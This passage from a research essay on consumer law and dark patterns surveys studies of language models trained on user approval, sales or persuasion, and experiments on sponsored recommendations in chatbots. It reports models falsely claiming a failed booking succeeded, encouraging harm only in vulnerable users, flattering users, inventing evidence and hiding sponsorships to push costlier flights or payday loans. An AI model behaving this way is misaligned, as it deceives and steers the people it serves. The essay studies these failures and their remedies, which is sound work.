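The software would choose the clearer wording if each confused customer cost the company more than about 56 percent of the value of a booking.

### Cost, benchmarks and effective persuasion

Willis and her co-authors acknowledge that an audit costs money and that a company's real customers are hard to find and question. But they point out that some regulators already require something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires drug companies to show that actual customers understand how to use certain medicines before selling them without a prescription. An audit of a few key facts may also cost less than examining thousands of versions of a website, though a small business with a single checkout page would not see that saving.

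Companies might also object that they cannot remove all confusion. Willis and colleagues cite research in which small changes made a considerable difference. In one experiment, a credit card website added a slider that showed the fee for transferring a balance, and the share of people who realized there was a fee rose from about a third to nearly three-fifths. But about two-fifths still did not know, far more than a 10 percent maximum would allow.

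Deciding how much confusion to allow is therefore hard. Willis and colleagues reply that American law already sets limits implicitly, because courts must decide how many confused people are too many. In a 1973 case about tire advertisements, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 10 or 15 percent of the public. But that figure concerned what an advertisement conveyed, while an audit would also count people who never read the page or arrived already confused. The same percentage would therefore be a much stricter standard in an audit.

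Willis argues that such a rule would not punish companies for being persuasive, because it would penalize false beliefs about material facts, not high sales. A hotel could still describe its garden so attractively that bookings doubled, as long as guests knew what they would pay. She deliberately leaves out manipulation that does not deceive anyone, because she sees no agreement in society on where fair persuasion ends. This makes her proposal easier to defend, but it would not cover a design that wears people down without misleading them.

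The proposal to treat all profitable confusion as unfair is harder to defend under current American law. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid. A company that had explained its price clearly would have a strong defense, because a customer who ignored the price could perhaps have avoided the injury. Willis argues that a sale based on a false belief undermines consumer protection and fair competition, whoever caused the belief, which is a reasonable argument for changing the law. The rebuttable presumption seems a smaller step, because it keeps the requirement that the company caused the confusion.

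Some scholars doubt that new approaches are needed. Hurwitz (2020), in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, argues that regulators should use existing consumer law against dark patterns before they adopt broader rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns that laws written for a particular technology tend to favor large established companies and become outdated quickly. Dickinson's criticism largely doesn't apply to Willis's proposals, because they would cover a website, a salesperson or a paper form equally. Willis made a similar criticism of detailed design rules in an earlier article, summarized in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*, where she argued that companies can follow such rules exactly and still deceive people.

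The Prime settlement is partly open to that criticism. It requires a clear button for declining, but Amazon could in principle provide one and still find other wording that leaves people unaware they have joined. An auditor would ask new members whether they knew they had subscribed. But Willis does not reject standard designs entirely. In *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard*, Watwe quotes her as suggesting that websites should have something like a building code, with features such as cancellation buttons that everyone recognizes.

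### What intent changes

The US deception test does not require intent, so Credit Karma would have been just as liable for its false claims even if it had never tested them.

A company's knowledge matters more when the FTC seeks money. Companies owe civil penalties for breaking ROSCA or the fees rule only if they knew or should have known that they were breaking it. Credit Karma had not broken any such rule, so the FTC could not have obtained civil penalties for its original conduct. The FTC could still have sought refunds in court, and a test result that the company attributed to false "certainty" would have helped show that the conduct was dishonest.

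Knowledge also matters to individual liability. The FTC charged two Amazon vice presidents with knowingly misleading consumers, according to Willkie's *FTC reaches historic $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon for deceiving customers* (2025). Judge Chun ruled before the trial that they would be personally liable if the FTC proved Amazon had violated the law. The FTC would have more difficulty proving that a manager knowingly misled consumers if the manager had only told a program to increase sign-ups and never looked at the pages it produced.

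This gives companies a reason not to ask why a version works. Credit Karma's staff wrote down an explanation, and the FTC quoted it. A company that automates its tests, or trains a language model on users' clicks, may have only a list of wordings and their click rates. The "should have known" standard reduces the benefit of staying ignorant, particularly if customers complain or ask for refunds. But the order against Credit Karma requires the company only to keep records of the research it does, not to find out whether people understand its claims.

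## Language models trained on user approval or on sales

Willis argued that software told only to maximize profit will end up deceiving customers. Researchers have since tested a similar idea by training language models on what an audience buys, chooses or approves of, and then checking how truthful the models' answers are. In most of these experiments, the audience is also a language model.

### Sales pitches trained on simulated buyers

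In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and likes. In the sales task, a model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote competing one-paragraph pitches for it. El and Zou instructed it to stay true to the description. Twenty simulated customers read two pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose the product they would buy. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played every customer, using short biographies of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

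El and Zou used these choices to train the model in two ways. In the simpler method, it learned to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products. They did the same for campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and for social media posts based on news articles.

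To identify misleading texts, GPT-4o, a separate model, answered a question about each one. For sales, the question used the phrase "unfair or deceptive" from Section 5 of the FTC Act. For elections and social media, the question was whether the text contained numbers missing from the source. Each cell in the table gives the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained version (50% means no improvement), followed by the share of texts GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

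| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred texts | 50.1%; 0.91% → 1.43% | 52.4%; 5.70% → 6.97% | 55.4%; 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, texts and comments | 50.5%; 0.91% → 1.27% | 53.0%; 5.70% → 7.23% | 57.5%; 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, preferred texts | 56.3%; 2.28% → 2.41% | 54.2%; 5.08% → 6.41% | 52.8%; 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama, texts and comments | 55.9%; 2.28% → 2.60% | 54.9%; 5.08% → 6.41% | 52.4%; 7.78% → 5.53% |

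The study's best-known result is that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The 14.0 percent rise was from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and in two of the three rounds it flagged exactly the same share before and after training. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by more, but its sales hardly improved.

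The firmer evidence on sales comes from a second set of simulated customers, whom El and Zou described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With this audience, the Llama model that also learned from comments won 57.1 percent of contests. The share of its pitches that GPT-4o flagged rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent and was higher after training in every round. But invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average with this audience.

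One of the products was a case for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch. Before training, the model's pitch described the case as protection for the watch and did not mention its material. After training on preferred texts, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials". After training on comments as well, it included "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. The case may be silicone, but the model had no basis for saying so. Legally, this is a specific factual claim about the product, the easiest kind to challenge. "High-quality materials" is vague praise that many buyers would not take as a statement of fact, though El and Zou note that it could still inflate their expectations.

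GPT-4o's verdicts are a rough guide to what a court would find. GPT-4o was asked whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimizes conduct that is probably unfair or deceptive, but a pitch can deceive people without recommending deception. In a human check of 20 sales pitches, 18 of GPT-4o's verdicts were right, but 20 pitches are too few to measure its error rate when flagged pitches are so rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in 100, about ten of the roughly 23 pitches it flagged before Llama's training would be false alarms.

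### Learning which users to mislead

An earlier experiment found much larger changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had simulated users rate a small Llama model's answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model on the ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process. They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

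- **Booking.** The assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the bad consequences, and more users went ahead.
- **Therapy.** Users wanted approval for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or theft. The assistant learned to encourage it.
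- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The assistant learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Only the booking assistant had to say something false to get a better rating. In the advice setting, the assistant could mislead people by omission. If it had been selling cigarettes, a true answer that left out the health risks could have been a misleading half-truth. The political answers were mostly flattery, which consumer law does not cover unless it affects a purchase or another commercial decision.

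In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested what happens if few users reward bad advice. They made only 2 percent of users "gameable", meaning they would give a thumbs up to harmful encouragement. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the groups apart when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

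This pattern would be hard to detect by testing users as a whole. If an auditor checked a random sample of customers and allowed 10 percent of them to be confused, an assistant that misled only 2 percent would pass. American and European authorities can instead judge a practice by its effect on the group it targets, but they would first have to discover that the group exists, and in this case no employee chose the group.

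Williams and colleagues tried several common safeguards, including mixing in standard safety training, in which the model learns from examples of harmless and harmful answers. These examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on published tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. Without the safety data, scores on those tests often did not change, and when only 2 percent of users were gameable, they did not change at all.

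Another safeguard used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant replaced false claims of success with attempts to talk users out of the trip, asking questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Such a question states nothing false, but it hides both the failed booking and the assistant's reason for bringing up the weather. The European directive covers both, because it lists a trader's motives among the things a presentation can deceive consumers about.

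No real person gave any of this feedback, and Williams and colleagues call their advice setting unrealistic. A real traveller would also find out about a missing ticket, although perhaps only after rating the conversation. The researchers mainly reply that very few users with gameable feedback are needed to produce the effect. They also found it in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but today's leading assistants are far more capable than any model they trained.

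### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A similar problem appeared in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model behind it, GPT-4o, on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy".

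OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces a statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

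A small calculation with invented numbers shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.4, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores higher when:

0.4 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w > 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w, which means w > 0.4

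Training still rewards frankness until the weight passes that threshold, when it starts to push the model towards flattery. The developer may see no sign of a problem before then.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those results and later called that decision wrong. Like Credit Karma's test of "pre-approved", the A/B test could not show whether the wording was accurate.

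Flattery is hard to classify legally. Telling someone that a poor business plan is brilliant expresses an opinion, and urging people to act on impulse resembles undue influence. But the rules on opinion and undue influence are hard to apply to a conversation where nobody is selling anything.

### What users reward

Meta has published a more precise test on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside those for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, giving this reward a small weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 percent, and tripling that weight raised it by 28 percent.

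The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and under strong training the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose. Such a goodbye misleads nobody about a product, so a rise in approval does not by itself indicate deception.

People also reward sycophantic answers, which is more worrying. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to a chatbot about personal conflicts. Those who had a sycophantic version rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return. Its answers were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Every sentence in such an answer could be true, but someone asking whether to forgive a brother would hear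 only one side.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than 50 percent longer after messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience than after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may prompt such claims. But a developer who rewarded long conversations could end up rewarding the claims too. If the chatbot were a paid product, such a claim would be a false statement about what the customer is buying.

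Companies do train on engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the artificial characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, with engagement depth rising by up to 19.4 percent. But Meta based its main reward on trained annotators' judgments, because it found users' behaviour too noisy. It also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, and used these predictions only to help choose training examples.

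### How much of the flattery comes from feedback

If user approval were the main cause of sycophancy, people's recorded choices should consistently favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues checked this in three large collections of choices between AI answers (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

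The collections differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In another collection, annotators from five countries favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing whose feedback to use. Inappropriate agreement can also come from the prompt, as well as from training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, it rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

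Two other studies traced sycophancy through the stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate example answers, and then usually learns from people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage. By the end of the imitation stage, each model had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models at every stage after the first abandoned a stated answer when the user objected.

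The two studies had conflicting results for the first stage, before models learn to imitate example answers. Yang and colleagues found that models at this stage gave up correct answers under pressure in 59 to 78 percent of cases, while Yao and colleagues found that this rarely happened. These models are not yet trained for conversation, so the results may depend heavily on how researchers question them.

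These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account. The open models learned from fixed collections of preferences, while OpenAI added ratings from its own users to a system that already worked. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), whether a model drifts towards or away from flattery depends on whether the reward favours agreement, which can vary between datasets. But the studies weaken any claim by a company that all of its model's flattery comes from what users wanted, because developers choose the example answers for the imitation stage.

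### Rewarding persuasion and penalizing deceit

A later study of persuasion, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a stronger effect than El and Zou did. Small models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made inventions easier to detect than in El and Zou's work. The reward was the rise in a simulated juror's stated probability of guilt.

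With a sceptical juror, who started at 10 percent, 100 steps of training increased the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, a task they had not practised. They also put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Such lines contain no false statement, and they are much too mild to count as an aggressive practice in European law.

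Some of the inventions were probably not deliberate lies, because the models made more mistakes as training went on when Wei and colleagues asked them whether particular invented claims were true. This has little effect on liability in the United States, where deception does not require intent. But it makes prevention harder, since a model that can't recognize its own inventions can't easily leave them out. Even so, teaching the models to spot inventions hardly reduced the number of misleading tactics they used.

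Instructions that listed the forbidden tactics helped at first, but the effect faded during training. A penalty worked better. For each forbidden tactic that another model detected, Wei and colleagues deducted the reward the prosecutor would gain by raising the juror's belief by 30 percentage points. The number of forbidden tactics fell by more than half from its starting level, but the models' persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter, much less than without the penalty. The penalty also removed pressure more effectively than distortions of fact.

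Training on business goals does not always make a model less honest. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of such training raised a model's rate of deception by only two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training aimed at honesty made another version of the model lie less often.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a commercial sales assistant trained on millions of real sales conversations to prefer replies that were followed by progress towards a sale. Javo was also trained on 34,000 examples of rules, such as making no claim that isn't in the shop's catalogue. In a trial on 100 websites, it sold more than GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 percent of its messages, compared with 0.56 percent for GPT-5.2. A version trained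 without the rule examples scored only slightly higher on a test of selling, 7.13 against 7.01 out of 10, so the rules seem to have prevented few sales.

Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody independent reviewed the statistics. A filter checked both assistants' statements about prices, discounts and shop policies before customers saw them, so the low rates reflect the filter as well as training. The auditors looked for unsupported claims, unauthorized offers and pressure tactics such as false urgency. They also checked whether the assistant admitted to being an AI and passed customers to a person when asked. They did not look for omissions, so a hotel's assistant that described the garden accurately but left out the nightclub next door would have passed.

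## Shopping advice and paid recommendations in chatbots

Anyone who talks to a shop's own sales assistant, such as Javo, can guess that the shop wants to sell something, but not which products it most wants to sell. A company usually gives the model behind its website chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, which customers do not see. Developers train models to follow these instructions over the customer's when the two conflict. More than 10,000 websites already use chatbot plugins from outside suppliers, according to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026). General assistants such as ChatGPT have also begun to carry advertising, though OpenAI promises that the ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers.

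### Advertising in the main assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes how they work. Users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see a labeled ad below an answer, visibly separated from it. OpenAI chooses the ad by its relevance to the conversation and by how much advertisers bid. If personalization is on, it may also draw on past chats. It does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages.

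The same page promises that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* adds that the company optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. These are factual claims to consumers, so the FTC could treat them as deceptive if they were false, much as it treated Hopper's promise of "no hidden fees". But the first promise covers only advertisers' influence. OpenAI could keep that promise and still release a model that flatters users, like the one it released in April 2025.

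According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and August 2026, when it allowed some health and finance ads. Later in August, Euronews reported that OpenAI was about to extend ads across Europe (*ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*, 2026). In October, OpenAI explained that a custom language model works out what a user wants over several messages and runs the ad auctions, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

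Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared their official positions as of May 2026:

- Microsoft's Copilot shows ads below its answers, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation.
- Google places ads above, below and in some countries within AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results. In January it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026).
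- Meta may use conversations with its assistant to choose the ads people see on its other services. It had not disclosed any paid placement in the chat itself.
- Perplexity lets people buy products in its app but says that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.
- Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and of unsolicited product placements.

Qiu and Mei found no documented case of advertisers bidding to change the text of an answer, although researchers have designed systems for it. So officially, the companies still keep ads separate from answers, but outsiders have few ways to check.

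In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, and New York had subpoenaed its records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The inquiry also covers the company's handling of health data, according to Mitchell's *State Attorneys General Launch Investigation Into OpenAI* (2026).

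Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that those representing people on lower incomes were more likely to receive ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The finding does not show whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers.

### An experiment with sponsored books

The best evidence of what could happen without that separation comes from two linked experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The 2,012 participants were regular e-book readers in the United States. In January and February 2026, each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models, including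 GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20 percent of the time.

The table gives the results for each version. The noticing score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scores zero.

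| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticing score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a conversation made little difference on its own. Instructing the assistant to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models. More than half of the people who chose a sponsored book after the open sales pitch would have chosen a different one if the assistant had described every book neutrally. Only 22 percent of those who heard the pitch reported any bias, although those who did could usually name the right books.

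False claims played a small part and were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. The assistants strongly praised nearly all the sponsored books, and they were 65 points more likely to tailor a description to the reader if the book was sponsored. They also added caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly.

Salvi and colleagues then checked which of these tactics were associated with successful persuasion. The best predictors were caveats about the alternatives, followed by sparse descriptions of them. This is only a correlation because the assistants chose their own tactics, and some readers may have invited both more caveats and more persuasion. But it suggests that a reviewer who checks only the claims about the promoted product would miss much of what persuades people.

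With a warning before the task and a "Sponsored" tag on each promoted book, the share of people choosing a promoted book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be chance. The margin of error also allows for a reduction of about 12 points, so the result does not rule out a meaningful effect. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Even so, more than half of the people who saw the labels chose a sponsored book, about twice the share for the neutral assistant.

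Harm to shoppers is harder to show. At the end, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between versions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Some people evidently cared about being steered, but most of those who had kept their book still kept it.

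As with StubHub's better seats, the experiment is strong evidence that choices changed but weak evidence of injury. Participants didn't spend their own money, and a disappointing novel is a small loss. A real advertiser might also promote a product that is worse or more expensive than its rivals, a possibility the experiment ruled out by choosing sponsors at random.

### When the sponsored flight costs twice as much

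In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. In the first test, the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among newer models, the rate ranged from 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

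On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64 percent of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49 percent of those who seemed disadvantaged. The researchers had not told the models to treat the two groups differently. The difference would complicate a legal case, because the FTC would need to know which users received which advice.

In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight on an airline that was not a sponsor. Most models brought up the sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues then used GPT-4o to check what the models told users about it:

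- They found no false statements about price, duration or stops.
- On average, models left out the price of the sponsored flight 21 percent of the time. This was mostly a habit of older or weaker models such as GPT-3.5, and several newer ones almost never did it.
- Models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it hid the sponsorship in nearly every case.

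These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. They first found that models hid the sponsorship only 3 percent of the time, but this figure was too low because the judging model had counted the word "sponsoring" in the assistants' private reasoning as telling the user. After correcting this and two other errors, they confirmed the main pattern. The ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average.

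They then added to the user's message a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. The share of sponsored recommendations fell from 47 to 1 percent for the ten models, and from 53 percent to zero for OpenAI's two. A table puts both prices side by side, much like the reminder of the other airline's fare that helped participants in the drip-pricing experiments. But a user has to know to ask for a table, and a company could write a system prompt that discourages the chatbot from providing one.

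A table also helps only if there are suitable options to compare. In another test, a user described money troubles to an assistant sponsored by payday lenders. OpenAI's two models mentioned such a lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 96 percent of theirs. Maier and colleagues counted mentions by searching for lenders' names, so a few may have been warnings. Still, an expensive loan, unlike a novel, could cause substantial injury.

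### Counting techniques and counting changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both what people chose, as Salvi and colleagues did, and what models wrote, as Wu and colleagues did. The Google DeepMind study covered 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influencing someone by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". This is close to the working definition used here, except for "deliberately", which is awkward to apply to wording a model picked up in training.

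The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their opinion on a topic from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, it had the same goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards instead. Everyone then gave a final opinion and could commit to acting on it, including with money.

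The cards were also one-sided, so a difference between the groups reflects what the conversation added beyond the selection of arguments. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could manipulate when told to and change what people believed and did. The results varied between topics and countries, so a reassuring result in one setting may not hold in another.

The most useful finding for the law is that the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. A regulator therefore cannot assume that suspicious phrases were material to anyone's decision just because there were many of them. A changed opinion also does not show that manipulation caused the change, since the model's honest arguments may have done so.

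DarkBench (Kran and colleagues, 2025) measures only the models' behaviour. It tests for several kinds of conversational dark pattern, including favouring particular brands such as the developer's own, flattery, encouraging people to keep talking, and "sneaking", or altering content beyond what the user asked for. Roughly half of the DarkBench conversations across 14 models contained dark patterns, according to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*.

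That figure comes from DarkBench's test prompts, some written by people and others by a language model, with another language model judging the answers. It does not estimate how often ordinary users meet manipulation. The categories also differ greatly in legal importance. An undisclosed preference for certain brands could mislead a shopper, while generating harmful content is a different kind of problem.

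### What users notice and whether warnings help

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice these patterns, which tests of models alone cannot show. Its 34 participants saw eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative answer and one neutral one. They readily noticed answers that claimed false authority, pried into private matters or seemed to serve a commercial agenda. They often missed flattery, politeness and excessive length, or regarded them as normal for a chatbot. A few recognized the manipulative answers but still liked them because they found them comforting or convenient.

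People recognized a commercial agenda here, while most of Salvi and colleagues' participants did not, probably because Shi and colleagues supplied the neutral answer for comparison. A shopper sees only one answer, just as a guest looking at a $180 room sees no sign of the missing fee.

An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), put advertisements in a chatbot's ordinary answers. Depending on the version, 67 to 88 percent of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One person thought the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that the study had 179 participants, some of whom preferred the answers with undisclosed ads. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) had similar results with a GPT-4 shopping assistant that asked people about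 their preferences and then nudged them towards one product.

If people rarely notice steering, a separate program could point it out. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool with an animated dog that monitors a conversation and warns the user. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an assistant that used scripted dark patterns. People followed 71.7 percent of the steered recommendations without warnings, and 53.7 percent when they were warned at the moment the pattern appeared.

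Briefing people about dark patterns beforehand made no significant difference, and neither did requiring a written response to each warning. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even with the best warning, people followed more than half of the steered advice.

The warning also worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 percent never flagged one that contained a dark pattern. They flagged only 4 percent of the flattering messages and followed 77 percent of the recommendations that came with flattery. People can apparently act more cautiously without being able to say what was wrong, so a survey asking users whether they felt manipulated would be a poor measure of harm.

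These warnings had more effect than the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment, perhaps because they appeared alongside the suspect message. They were also about the assistant's behaviour, whereas a label identifies a product as sponsored and leaves the reader to work out that the advice is biased. But the tasks were too different to confirm either explanation.

### Which findings resemble a hidden fee

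The closest equivalent to drip pricing in these studies is a model that recommends a more expensive flight without mentioning its price. Existing law can deal with this fairly easily, because cost is presumptively material in the United States. The newer models that Wu and colleagues tested rarely did this. A customer would also normally see the price before paying, which would raise the familiar question of whether later disclosure is enough.

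Hidden sponsorship is much more common, and it is also a specific fact that the company knows and the user does not. Wu and colleagues point out that the FTC has already treated it as deceptive to present a ranking as objective when companies paid for their positions. Sponsorship is less clearly material than a fee. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which disclosing advertising made people trust an assistant less because it seemed less neutral. This suggests that people care about sponsorship, and it gives companies a reason not to disclose it.

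A company could cite the labelled version of the book experiment in its defence. If people choose sponsored books almost as often when they know about the sponsorship, the missing label may not have affected their decision. The best answer is that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the advice. Although the labels were on the screen, only 35 percent of the books people thought were being promoted were really sponsored, counting people who noticed no promotion as zero.

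Most of the remaining tactics involve emphasis or tone. An assistant withholds nothing by warmly praising a sponsored novel. A caveat about a rival can be a half-truth if it also applies to the sponsored product and the assistant doesn't say so. A short, dull description of the rival is harder to classify, since it may contain every fact a buyer needs.

The book experiment shows roughly how much of an assistant's influence comes from tactics that disclosure does not address. The persuasive assistant raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral one. With labels and a warning, the increase was still 28.7 points, so disclosure removed about one-sixth of the effect. In the flight experiments, by contrast, showing the total price and letting people start over removed about two-fifths of the effect of fees revealed late.

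Qiu and Mei describe the difficulty by dividing commercial influence into four levels: mentioning a product, framing the information about it, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping preferences over time. Current labels are designed for the first. To measure influence at any level, they compare two probabilities:

influence = P(product chosen with the intervention) − P(product chosen without it)

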